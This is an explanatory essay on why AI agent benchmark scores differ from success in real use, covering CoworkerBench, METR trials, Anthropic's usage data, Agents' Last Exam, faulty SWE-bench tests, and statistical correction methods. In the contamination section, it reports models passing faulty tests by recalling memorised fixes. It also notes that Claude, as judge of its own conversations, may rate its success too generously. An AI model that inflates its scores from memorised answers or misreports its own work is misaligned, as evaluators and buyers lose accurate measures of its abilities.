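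*AlphaEval* contrasts these scores with those on benchmarks that have clear instructions and finds a large gap between research and practice. But its tasks differ from those in ordinary benchmarks in many ways. Agents might have scored low on the human resources tasks because the requests were vague, the documents were hard to read, or the tasks used a stricter kind of grading. Separating these causes would require a second version of each task with the instructions written out in full. The benchmark is more useful as a sample of real demand than as a measure of how much vague instructions lower scores.

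CoworkerBench comes closer to separating vagueness from difficulty, because its technical work is deliberately easy. In one task, the agent is a television programming director who has to move an advertiser's slot. The email to the advertiser is easy to write, but the hard part is knowing not to offer a new slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing, a rule in a contract among the agent's files. The strongest agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, got this right on one of three attempts.

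Across the benchmark's 566 checks, agents passed 92.8% of those whose difficulty was technical and 69.7% of those whose difficulty came from the people around the agent. All 20 combinations of model and reasoning effort did better on the technical checks. Agents did worst on checks of discretion and fairness, passing 61.3%.

The 23-point gap nonetheless results from the benchmark's design. The builders deliberately combined easy technical work with difficult colleagues, so a benchmark with harder technical work could reverse the gap. They also kept only 100 of the 3,354 tasks they generated, and at least one of four models had failed each of those 100 at least once. This selection makes the scores lower than they would be on a random sample of office days.

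The builders also had 54 professionals do the same workdays. The average agent beat the professionals on everything except discretion, where it did no better. So the agent's mistakes with colleagues are no reason for a firm to choose a new employee over the agent. But a firm that wants to know how much of the agent's work it can accept still has to count those mistakes.

### METR's messiness scores and the trend over time

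METR's 2025 messiness scores were an early attempt to separate the effect of such features from that of task length. METR predicted agents' success rate on each task from how long the task takes a person, and agents succeeded less often than predicted on messier tasks.

This accounts for length better than AlphaEval does, but it doesn't account for difficulty. Two tasks can each take a person an hour even though one needs far more skill, and the messier task may also be the harder one. Poor specification was only one of the features in the messiness score, so the drop of about 8.1% per point doesn't show how much missing details alone reduce performance. The paired software experiments are stronger evidence of that effect, although they cover only one kind of work.

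More reassuringly, METR found that agents improved about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. A benchmark of clean tasks would therefore have given too high a score but roughly the right rate of progress. METR's 2026 work, which revised its set of tasks and had maintainers review agents' code, is more relevant to task mix and grading than to messiness.

There is little later evidence on the trend. In the paired experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered a larger share of its success rate with full instructions by asking questions than the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. This suggests that the gap is narrowing, but Sonnet 4 also had up to 100 turns per issue, compared with 30 for Sonnet 3.5.

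Some skills may not follow the general trend. Barres and colleagues compared agents' results with an index of general AI capability from Epoch AI. The index had a correlation of 0.30 with how often agents kept a confidence, and 0.87 with how often they passed the other checks. When agents reasoned more, they failed to do something they should have 30% less often, but did something they shouldn't have only 10% less often. An accounting firm that handles confidential client information can't assume that an agent with a higher benchmark score will be more discreet.

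## Looking for ways evaluations understate agents

Agents do worse when their instructions are incomplete, so a benchmark with complete instructions probably overstates how well they do on vaguely specified work. But other influences can make a benchmark score lower than agents' success rate in actual use. Users avoid giving agents work they expect to go badly, and they correct mistakes along the way. Some benchmark builders look for tasks that agents fail, and some tests reject correct work. Field trials used to check a benchmark can also lose the tasks on which AI helps most.

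### Users choose the tasks

People choose which tasks to give an agent, so those tasks may not be a representative sample of their work. An accountant who has seen the agent botch two letters to difficult clients will probably write the third herself and have the agent chase late payments instead.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often its model succeeds on tasks that users choose. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates an overall success rate of 67% in a random sample of about a million conversations from one week in November 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. The rate was 61% for software development and 78% for managing everyday personal tasks. In a second sample of about a million records, mostly from businesses that build on Claude, the success rate was 49%.

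Claude itself judged whether it had completed each task by reading the anonymised transcript, without asking the user. The researchers compared its verdicts with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations in which users had left feedback. Claude's verdicts agreed better with the human's when it answered a simple question about success than when it answered a complex one. The researchers are confident that their measures point in the right direction but warn against treating any of them as exact.

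A transcript also leaves out whatever happened afterwards. If someone files a tax form that Claude filled in wrongly, the conversation may still look like a success. The earlier formula for correcting a model judge shows how much such errors could matter. Suppose Claude, as the judge, passes 95% of the conversations that really succeeded. If it also passes 20% of the failures, a measured success rate of 67% means a true rate of about 63%. If it passes half of the failures, the true rate is only 38%. A judge could plausibly pass that many, since four of the five models that graded CoworkerBench without a checklist missed more than half of the failed runs.

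Taken at face value, though, the figures contradict the idea that AI does best on the kind of work that benchmarks contain. A benchmark consisting only of these software requests, with Claude as the judge, would have produced a score of 61%, 6 points below the rate for all conversations (a composition effect of −6 points). Part of the difference may come from the judge, because a program that crashes often leaves an error message in the conversation, while a bad holiday plan doesn't.

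Users who choose tasks affect the same two numbers as managers who route them. If they bring more of the kinds of task Claude does well, they change the deployed mix, d, and the composition effect falls. If they bring easier examples of each kind, they raise acceptance in use, r, which mainly lowers the effect of conditions.

### Users correct the work

A benchmark usually gives an agent one attempt and no help. At work, someone can point out what is wrong with the agent's first draft, which also raises r.

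Suppose the accounting firm's staff return each rejected piece of work once with a comment, and the agent then fixes 40% of it. With the firm's original made-up figures, acceptance in use rises from 65% to 79% for exact tasks and from 35% to 61% for vague ones. Overall success in use rises from 50% to 70%, so the gap between it and the benchmark score shrinks from 28 points to 8. The effect of conditions falls from −4 points to −19, and the composition effect falls from 12 to 7. The grading error stays at 20 because the benchmark hasn't changed. If the agent fixed 56% of the rejected work, the benchmark score would equal success in use.

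Anthropic's two samples give a rough idea of whether 40% is plausible. Users of Claude.ai can correct Claude over several turns, whereas each business record contains a single request and reply. If the two samples held the same tasks, and corrections explained the whole difference between 49% and 67%, then corrections would turn about 35% of failures (18 of every 51) into successes. But the samples hold different tasks, and some of the single exchanges may come from the middle of a longer job, so Claude may have marked work as unsuccessful even though a later step completed it. Most of the evidence from Claude.ai also concerns conversations, not agents working through many steps with tools.

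Corrections take time, which a success rate doesn't measure. Claude estimated that users spent an average of about 15 minutes on tasks that would have taken a person 3.1 hours alone. If that is roughly right, corrections take little time, but an accountant who has to explain a client's history to the agent may spend much longer.

### Longer tasks in use than on METR's benchmark

Appel and colleagues also compared Claude's success with METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time. They grouped conversations by type of work, plotted each type's success rate against Claude's estimate of how long the work would take a person, and fitted a straight line.

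In the business sample, the success rate fell from around 60% on tasks under an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and the trend line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. For Claude.ai, the trend line would cross 50% at about 19 hours if extended. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which produced most of the conversations, has a time horizon of 2 hours on METR's benchmark.

Appel and colleagues think that users of Claude.ai manage longer tasks partly by breaking them into steps and correcting course after each one. They also stress that METR assigns a fixed set of tasks, while users choose what to bring. A user can consider whether Claude is likely to succeed, how hard the problem would be to explain, and how much time success would save. In its shorter summary, Anthropic (2026) calls this a form of selection bias, because users bring tasks they are more confident will work.

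If people avoid giving an agent tasks they expect it to fail, the observed success rate overstates what the model can do across everything they might have asked. But a firm that wants to know how often its staff will accept an agent's work should include this selection effect, because its staff will choose tasks too. The rate would mislead the firm only if it were used to predict success on the tasks staff have so far kept for themselves.

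The 19-hour estimate is sensitive to small scoring errors. The line falls by only about one percentage point for each extra hour, so if Claude judged its own work 5 points too generously, the crossing would move to about 14 hours. The line for businesses is steeper, so the same error would move its crossing less, from 3.5 hours to about 2, which is METR's figure. Estimates for this model run from 8 minutes, when maintainers judged its code, to 19 hours, depending on who chose the tasks, who judged the work and whether anyone helped.

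Appel and colleagues also warn that the success rate may not rise when a better model comes out, because people may bring it harder versions of the same tasks.

### Benchmarks built to be hard

If every new agent scores 95% on a benchmark, buyers can't use it to tell which agent is best. Benchmark builders therefore have a reason to look for tasks that current agents fail, which can make agents' scores lower than their success rates in actual use.

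*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a very hard benchmark that programs can mostly grade. More than 250 professionals contributed work from 55 fields, including manufacturing, music and finance. The builders asked them for past projects that had taken days or weeks. Each contributor supplied the input files, the expected result and a way to evaluate it. If a contributor proposed only asking a language model whether the result looked right, the builders rejected the proposal and redesigned the task to produce something checkable. A minority of tasks, such as those that produce a video, still need a model to grade them by answering narrow yes-or-no questions.

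In one task, the agent receives a model of a part and the process settings, and has to simulate how plastic fills the mould and report pressures, forces and times. A program compares each figure with a hidden reference and allows an error of 1%. Claude Opus 4.7 set up the simulation but estimated some of the figures instead of taking them from a finished run, and received just under half marks.

Many tasks also have conditions that an agent must meet before it gets any credit. One agent had to transcribe an orchestral recording and delivered a music file, but not the required printed score or screenshot. It scored zero, and the grader never assessed whether the notes were right.

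The builders sorted the 152 public tasks into three overlapping tiers. The table shows the share of tasks that three of the strongest set-ups completed in full. ALE-Claw is the builders' own software for running a model as an agent.

| Agent | Near-Term (67 tasks) | Full-Spectrum (55) | Last-Exam (38) | All public tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0% | 24.0% |
| ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5 | 32.8% | 23.6% | 2.6% | 23.0% |
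| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0% | 22.0% |

No set-up completed more than one of the 38 tasks in the hardest tier of *Agents' Last Exam*, and the average was below 1%. That is partly true by definition, since *Agents' Last Exam* describes this tier as the workflows on which most agents get nothing right. The comparison with Terminal-Bench is better evidence that work can be checkable without being easy. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench but only 23.3% on the Linux tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*. Programs grade both benchmarks, so automatic grading can't explain the 59-point difference.

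Difficulty affects the decomposition through b, the benchmark's mix. If a firm's tasks all resembled the Near-Term tier, and Codex did as well on them as it did in the test, it would succeed on 38% of them. The overall score of 24% would then be 14 points too low, and the composition effect would account for the whole gap. But for a firm that gave Codex only work like the Last-Exam tier, the overall score would be too high.

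The test conditions probably lower the score as well. Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and found that about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or taking the wrong approach. They concluded that the agents mainly lacked specialist knowledge. An engineer who uses simulation software every week could have told the agent to wait for the results. The five-hour limit on each run matters less, because only 3.8% of runs reached it.

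Newer agents do much better. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the research centre that co-leads the benchmark, reported a pass rate of 30.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Claude Opus 5.5 later reached 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra 34.2%, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, an archived leaderboard from a company that helps fund the project. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers a newer list of 122 tasks, on which Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%, ahead of Kimi 3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 at 43.4% and Astra at 42.6%. These rates combine all the tasks, so they don't show how the newest agents do on the hardest ones.

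Opus scored 5 points higher on the new list than on the old one, and Astra scored 8 points higher. Opus's lead over Astra shrank from 4 points to one task. A buyer who saw only that the top score had risen from 38.2% to 45.9% could easily mistake part of the increase for progress.

Hard benchmarks can still leave out the work that agents find hardest in an office. Before accepting a task for *Agents' Last Exam*, reviewers check that the instructions contain enough information to reach the right result. The tasks' difficulty lowers the score and the complete instructions probably raise it, but nobody has measured which effect is larger for work like the firm's.

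### Tests that reject correct work

Selecting tasks that agents fail raises the share of tasks with broken tests, because agents fail those too. Suppose a builder has 1,000 candidate tasks, and 50 have tests that reject every correct solution. An agent solves 80% of the other 950. If the builder keeps only the tasks the agent failed, 190 sound tasks and all 50 broken ones remain. Broken tasks were 5% of the candidates but are 21% of the benchmark, so a perfect agent would score 79%.

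In the final review for *Agents' Last Exam*, experts check, among other things, that the grading isn't impossibly narrow. Human reviewers also checked SWE-bench Verified, but they missed many faulty tests, which OpenAI revealed in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems:

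- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details of one particular solution.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description never mentioned.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One problem with narrow tests involves a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The task is to make the tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a function expects. The original developer wrote a function called "get_annotation" for this, and the tests import it by name, so an agent that solves the problem using a function with a different name fails before the tests start. In a problem with wide tests, the original change fixed three faults in a mathematics library, but the description covers only one of them. Agents often fixed that one but failed the tests for the other two.

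The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found difficult. It comes to 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the benchmark's problems, and some of those may have faults too.

These faults lower g, the automatic pass rate, without changing a, the rate at which people would accept the same work. They therefore make the grading error smaller or negative, as the outdated checks in OSWorld did. Strict tests take more points from strong agents than from weak ones, so the benchmark's trend understates progress. If the faulty tests reject all acceptable code on those 82 problems, an agent that writes acceptable code for 40% of all problems loses about 7 points, and one that does so for 95% loses about 16.

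The actual loss is probably smaller, because a faulty test doesn't lower an agent's score when its code is wrong anyway. METR's maintainers almost never found valid work in code that had failed the tests. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which counted tests that could reject good work rather than good work that had been rejected. But the agents in METR's review passed the tests on only about 58% of attempts. For an agent that passes 80%, faulty tests could account for a much larger share of the remaining failures.

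OpenAI's choice of problems also determined which errors it could find. An agent may pass a problem every time because the tests are so lenient that they accept bad code, and an audit of frequent failures will mostly miss such problems.

Reducing one kind of grading error can increase the other. The data company Mercor (2026) made a grader stricter towards agents that hedge by offering several answers. The new grader was much better at catching them, but it also wrongly rejected 8.0% of good answers, up from 5.3%. Mercor thought the change was worthwhile. On a benchmark where 60% of answers are right, the extra wrong rejections would lower an agent's score by about 1.6 points.

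### Solutions that models have already seen

OpenAI's audit also found contamination, which means that a model's training data included a benchmark's problems or solutions. Contamination raises scores, so it makes evaluations overstate agents' abilities, but it is easy to confuse with the error that lowers scores because both occur in the same problems.

OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out anything they had memorized. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for some problems. Gemini did so when given only a problem's identification number.

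Contamination mostly changes the effect of conditions, not the grading error. A remembered fix is usually a good fix that passes the tests and that a maintainer would accept, so both g and a go up. But the model can't have memorised the fix for a fault found in the firm's own software next month, so r stays the same and the difference between a and r grows.

A model can also pass a faulty test from memory. One problem requires a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name. OpenAI counted 31 problems, or 6.2% of the benchmark, that GPT-5.2 solved although they should have been almost impossible. A rising score may therefore come partly from models remembering what the tests require.

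The two errors do not necessarily cancel out. Their sizes depend on what each model saw in training, so two equally able models can get different scores. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, and the entry in Epoch AI's benchmark collection, *SWE-bench Verified*, labels it "Flawed".

### Field trials that lose the tasks AI helps with most

Given these problems, an alternative to benchmarks is to watch people work. METR did this with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

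The result seems to support the view that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. METR (2025) was concerned that readers would overgeneralise it and conclude that AI tools weren't capable or useful, especially since METR had recently found that AI could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. Both findings can be true, because the trial compared AI with experts working on their own projects, and it measured time. A developer can accept everything an AI writes and still finish later than if she had written it herself.

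METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and the new developers' time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include a small slowdown, but METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger than these estimates because of how the tasks got into the trial.

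When METR surveyed the developers, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. These percentages count developers rather than tasks, and METR believes that only a minority of tasks and developers are missing.

A few missing tasks can still change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has nine issues that take four hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 38 with AI, a saving of 32%. If she leaves the 20-hour issue out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

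METR also had trouble recruiting and keeping developers, since more of them now refused to do half of their work without AI. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it is. Others started an agent and worked on something unrelated while they waited, so their recorded hours may be wrong.

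This kind of selection distorts the evidence people use to estimate the gap between a benchmark score and success in use, but it doesn't change the gap itself. A trial that loses whole kinds of task on which AI does well misrepresents d. If it loses the best examples of each kind, its estimate of r is too low. Both losses make success in use look worse than it is, so the benchmark looks more optimistic than it is.

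People bring Claude.ai the tasks they expect AI to do well. Participants in the trial held back some tasks of this kind because they might have had to do them without AI, so the selection there was nearly the reverse. Comparing a benchmark with either source could therefore misstate the size of the gap, and perhaps its direction.

METR calls its new data very weak evidence about how much AI's effect has grown, and it is considering other study designs. It could run shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none. Developers would have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but those who dislike working without AI would have more reason not to take part. A third option is to give everyone a fixed set of tasks. This would stop developers from withholding tasks, but the researchers would have to choose the tasks themselves,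 as benchmark builders do.

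## Estimating success on the work an organisation actually deploys

METR had to ask developers to do some tasks without AI because it wanted to measure how much time AI saves. A firm that only wants to know how often its staff will accept an agent's work can sample work the agent has already done. Nobody has to give up AI for this, so staff have no reason to withhold tasks.

### From a list of tasks to an estimate

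1. **Define the deployed tasks.** The firm chooses a period, a version of the agent and a rule for what counts as one task. It also decides whether to judge the agent's first draft or the version staff ended up with. The routing log supplies the list. A firm that hasn't bought an agent yet can list past tasks it would have handed over, and run the agent on the files as they stood before anyone did the work.
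2. **Draw tasks at random.** If colleagues choose "typical" tasks, they will probably remember the ones that went unusually well or badly. Tasks that someone abandoned halfway stay on the list.
3. **Group the tasks by how someone can check success.** The four levels in the routing log will do: by program, by comparison with a record, by judgment, or by later events.
4. **Have experts judge a random sample from each group.** A program may be able to check its whole group, but experts should still look at a few of its verdicts.
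5. **Combine the results by deployed share.** The firm multiplies each group's acceptance rate by the group's share of deployed tasks, d, and adds up the results.

Suppose the accounting firm's agent handled 600 unusual invoices and 300 replies to clients over ten months. The accountants judge 60 of each and accept 39 invoices (65%) and 21 replies (35%). The estimated success rate is 2/3 × 65% + 1/3 × 35% = 55%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Pooling the 120 verdicts would give 50%, because replies make up half of the sample but only a third of the work. The firm can group all 900 tasks before sampling. If it had 90,000, it would draw perhaps 2,000 at random, group those, and use each group's share to estimate d.

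The firm could instead judge the same fraction of each group, or 80 invoices and 40 replies. The overall margin would hardly change (8.5 points instead of 9), but the margin for replies alone would grow from 12 points to 15. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend equal fractions as a starting point. They took collections of outputs that people had already judged in full, made estimates using only a sample of the verdicts, and compared each estimate with the result from the full set.

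They also tried collecting more human verdicts from groups where an automatic grader's scores implied more uncertainty. Across 19 question-answering systems, this made the estimates more accurate for 13. It halved the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) for one system but raised it by 72% for another. For that second system, the grader's scores implied almost no uncertainty about the highest-scoring group, so the rule cut the sample there from 25 answers to five, although people rejected 23% of the answers in that group. The rule also identified the best system slightly less often than sampling the same fraction of every group did (97.2% of the time compared with 99.1%). A buyer choosing between agents therefore has even less reason than other firms to use the more complicated rule.

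### Reweighting benchmark results

Expert time is expensive, so a firm may prefer to reuse a benchmark's results. If the benchmark's builders publish a success rate for each type of task, the firm can average those rates, weighting each by that type's share of its own work. This doesn't correct for lenient grading or different conditions, so the accounting firm's agent would still score 70%, 20 percentage points above its success rate in use.

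Reweighting doesn't work when the benchmark leaves out a type of task the firm gives the agent. If the benchmark includes invoices but no replies to clients, there is no success rate to weight for replies, which are a third of the firm's work. Leaving out the replies and rescaling the rest assumes that the agent does equally well on both. Without that assumption, success on replies could be anything from 0% to 100%, so overall success could be anything from 43% to 77%, even if the 65% for invoices is exactly right for the firm.

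A success rate for one type of task can also mislead when tasks of that type differ. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, using issues from the web framework Django that contained no error messages of certain kinds. Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed 9 of the 59 issues in the shortest group and 7 of the 14 in the longest, a 78% success rate across the two groups. A company whose Django issues are all long should expect a rate closer to 50%, though 14 issues are too few for a precise estimate.

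Splitting the type by length would help, but repeated splitting soon leaves too few tasks in some categories. When Asgari and colleagues sorted SWE-bench Verified by features such as project and length, they got 89 categories, 30 of which contained a single task, so the agent's success rate in each of those 30 can only be 0% or 100%.

The study, from November 2026, looked for ways to predict an agent's score on a full benchmark by running only a few of its tasks. One method takes a task from each category in turn. For GPT 5.2 Codex, running 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified gave a success rate within 0.8 percentage points of the full score and cut the cost from $225 to $47. This is useful to a developer who retests an agent after every change. But the 0.8 points measure how well the method predicts the benchmark score, not success in use. For the accounting firm's agent, even a perfect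 prediction of the score would overstate success in use by 28 points.

The method was sometimes inaccurate even for that purpose. On a benchmark of competitive programming problems, its median error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for a random sample of the same size. This may be partly because taking tasks from each category in turn gives small categories too much weight.

Asgari and colleagues also had a language model pick the tasks it rated hardest. On SWE-bench Verified, a typical agent failed 53 of the 100 tasks chosen this way, compared with about 27 of 100 random ones. Choosing tasks this way is good for finding faults to fix, but the success rates estimated from them were off by a median of 26 points. A firm that looks for tasks its agent does badly should keep them out of the sample it uses to estimate success.

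### When some of the work goes unchecked

Staff may use an agent's work without recording whether it was any good, or a client may never reply. Let u be the share of tasks that nobody checked, s the success rate on the checked tasks, and m the unknown success rate on the unchecked ones. Overall success is the average of the two, weighted by their shares:

success = (1 − u)s + um

The unknown rate m can't be below 0 or above 1. Putting in those two values gives the lowest and highest possible success:

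**(1 − u)s ≤ success ≤ (1 − u)s + u**

If 40% of tasks go unchecked and 80% of the checked ones succeed, the overall success rate lies between 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, if every unchecked task failed, and 0.48 + 0.40 = 0.88, if every one succeeded. *Partial identification and missing data* (2017), a university text, starts from the same split between observed and missing outcomes. Horowitz and Manski (1995) developed bounds for surveys that some people don't answer. These bounds don't need the untestable assumption about non-respondents that an exact figure usually requires.

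The range is u wide, however many tasks the firm has. Reporting 80% would mean assuming that the unchecked work is as good as the checked work. If the firm is confident that the unchecked work is no better, the upper limit falls to 80%. That assumption is plausible when staff skip the work that is hardest to judge, but not when they skip work that looks fine. Even without it, the range can sometimes show whether a benchmark score is too high. A score of 90% would be too high whatever the results on the unchecked tasks, while a score of 78% could be too high or too low.

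The firm can narrow the range by checking a few of the missing tasks. Suppose it draws 100 of the unchecked tasks at random and experts find 45 acceptable. The estimate becomes

0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.66

The firm can reasonably treat s as known if it is describing a past period in which it has a verdict on every task in the checked 60%. The only uncertainty then comes from the audit. The 95% interval is 1.96 × 0.4 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 100), or about ±0.04, so success is probably between 0.62 and 0.70. If s comes from a random sample of 300 of the checked tasks, the interval widens to about ±0.05.

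The audit can have missing verdicts too. Suppose some files have disappeared, so the experts can judge only 80 of the 100 tasks, and they accept 36. Then between 36 and 56 of the 100 were acceptable, which puts overall success between 0.62 and 0.70 before allowing for sampling error, an 8-point range instead of a 40-point one. A random sample that leaves most tasks unjudged doesn't create this problem, because the tasks are left out by chance. The share u should therefore count only tasks that went unjudged for other reasons.

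### Combining many automatic grades with a few expert ones

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine many cheap but possibly biased verdicts, such as a model judge's, with a small number of trusted ones. An automatic grader marks every output and experts mark a random sample. The firm then subtracts the grader's average error in the sample from its pass rate on the rest:

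**estimate = F − (f − y)**

F is the grader's pass rate on the outputs that only the grader marked. On the outputs that experts also marked, f is the grader's pass rate and y is the experts' acceptance rate.

The accountants accepted 40 of the 100 letters they marked, while the firm's model judge passed 54 of them. The judge also passed 57% of another 1,000 letters. If the firm had drawn the 100 letters at random from all 1,100, it could subtract the 14-point difference from 57% to estimate that the accountants would accept 43%.

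The 95% interval is

±1.96 × √(V₁/n + V₂/N)

where n is the number of outputs that experts marked, N is the number that only the grader marked, V₁ is the variance of the difference between the grader's mark and the expert's, and V₂ is the variance of the grader's marks on the N outputs. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, V₁ is 0.20 and V₂ is 0.25, which gives a margin of 9.3 points. The accountants' 100 verdicts alone would give 40% with a margin of 9.6 points, so the judge's thousand extra marks add almost nothing.

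A poor enough grader can even make the estimate worse. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the grader an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = y + λ(F − f)

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. The data determine the best weight, and in large samples the resulting estimate is essentially never less precise than one based on the experts' verdicts alone. For the letters, the best weight is about 0.53, which gives an estimate of 42% with a margin of 8 points.

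Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of expert verdicts that such a combination is worth:

effective verdicts = n ÷ (1 − ρ²(1 − n/T))

Here T is the total number of outputs and ρ is the correlation between the grader's marks and the experts'. For the letters ρ² is 0.35, so combining the accountants' 100 verdicts with the grader's marks gives an estimate about as precise as 146 verdicts alone would. Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using a grader whose ρ² is below 0.2.

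Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested the approach with a real judge of about the same quality as the firm's. Experts had reviewed 568 conversations with AI assistants for whether the assistant's behaviour posed a security risk. The judge overestimated the share of risky conversations by about 13 percentage points. When Merad and colleagues used only 100 of the expert verdicts, the combined estimates corrected this bias and were as precise as estimates from 143 to 157 expert verdicts alone.

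The method makes no assumption about how accurate the grader is, but it does need these conditions:

- **The expert-marked outputs and the rest come from the same population.** Drawing the experts' sample at random ensures this. Merad and colleagues say that it is the assumption people break most often, typically by reusing expert verdicts from an earlier period.
- **Nobody has tuned the grader on the expert-marked outputs.** Arawjo warns that even looking through the disagreements and adjusting the judge's prompt counts as tuning. The firm needs a separate set of letters for that.
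- **The sample is large enough.** Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert verdicts for each agent or version under comparison, while Merad and colleagues suggest about 50 per group for the usual interval.

The judge must also stay the same throughout. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that changing the balance of accepted and rejected examples in a judge's prompt could raise the reported accuracy but not lower it. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, although the judge remained unreliable on individual items. The study tested only one judge on one model, so other judges may behave differently.

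The correction used earlier for this judge gave 45%, with a margin of 14 points. That method suits a new batch with a different share of good letters, but prediction-powered inference gives a narrower interval if all the letters come from one population.

For pass-or-fail grades, simple grouping gives the same answer. The accountants accepted 36 of the 54 letters that the judge passed and 4 of the 46 that it failed. The judge passed 56.7% of all 1,100 letters, so the estimate is 0.567 × 36/54 + 0.433 × 4/46 = 0.42. Liu and colleagues found that the formula also adds little to grouping when scores are finer. In their three collections of human preferences, skipping the grouping by score raised the mean squared error by 7% to 62%. Once they had made ten groups, the best possible correction of this kind removed only another 1.00% to 5.27% of the error. A firm that already groups its outputs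 by the judge's score can therefore do without the extra formula. Too many groups can make the estimate worse, though. With 100 verdicts on one collection, Liu and colleagues' grouping left most groups with only two verdicts, and fewer groups worked better.

A judge that agrees closely with people can still mislead a buyer comparing two agents. In a simulated example by Arawjo, a developer tests a plainer writing style that is truly 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale. The judge's agreement with people is 0.83 out of 1, but it is biased towards long texts and scores the plainer style 0.08 points lower than the other. Correcting the scores with 15 human marks for each style puts the plainer one 1.43 points ahead, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

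### When experts disagree

None of these methods can correct problems with the experts' own judgements. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 19 people working on products that use language models, notes that human evaluators interpret the same criterion differently and that their standards drift. It mentions a Google team that wanted to know whether AI-generated podcasts were entertaining and found both yes-or-no ratings and rating scales inadequate.

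Some disagreement arises because the question is ambiguous. If one accountant thinks "acceptable" means ready to send and another thinks it means worth editing, the firm should reword the question and have them judge again. Other disagreement reflects different needs. Suppose one partner would accept 70% of the agent's letters and another would accept 50%, and each signs the letters to their own clients. If the first partner handles 80% of the clients, the acceptance rate in use is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 66%, provided that the letters are similar. The partners don't need to agree on every letter, because each decides only whether to accept letters to their own clients.

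The rule for combining experts' verdicts can change the result a great deal. If three experts each have an independent 60% chance of accepting a letter, a majority accepts it 65% of the time, but all three accept it only 22% of the time. The firm should use the rule it follows at work, and choose it before anyone sees the results. It can also slip a few letters into the pile twice to see how often an expert contradicts their own earlier verdict. Merad and colleagues say their software doesn't yet handle experts who disagree with each other or with themselves.

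### Results that arrive months later

The tax office may query a return in November that the agent helped prepare in April, and until then the return counts as unchecked. Suppose the agent worked on 200 returns and the tax office has settled 150 of them after six months, 135 without a correction. The success rate on settled returns is 90%, but the rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 67.5% to 92.5%, depending on the other 50. The settled returns may well be the simpler ones, in which case 90% would probably overstate the rate for all 200.

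The firm should follow the same 200 returns until they are settled. If it counted whatever the tax office settled each month, it would mix work from different seasons and perhaps from different versions of the agent. It also shouldn't count a return as a success just because the tax office didn't query it, since the office doesn't examine every return closely. A second accountant could recheck a random sample of these returns.

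Experts can judge the pending returns now, but their approval is a forecast, which the firm can correct as it would correct a model judge. If experts approved 95% of last year's returns and 90% turned out to be right, they were 5 percentage points too generous. Subtracting 5 points from this year's approval rate assumes that neither the returns nor the agent has changed much. Merad and colleagues say people violate this assumption most often, and agents are improving so quickly that they may change a lot in a year.

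### When staff start to trust the agent

An estimate also goes out of date when people change what they give the agent. If replies to clients grow from a third of its work to half, the firm can reweight its existing results, and expected success falls from 55% to 50%. But the new replies may be ones that accountants used to think too delicate for an agent. The 35% acceptance rate came from easier replies, so the new estimate may be too high. Reweighting a benchmark has the same weakness when tasks of the same type differ.

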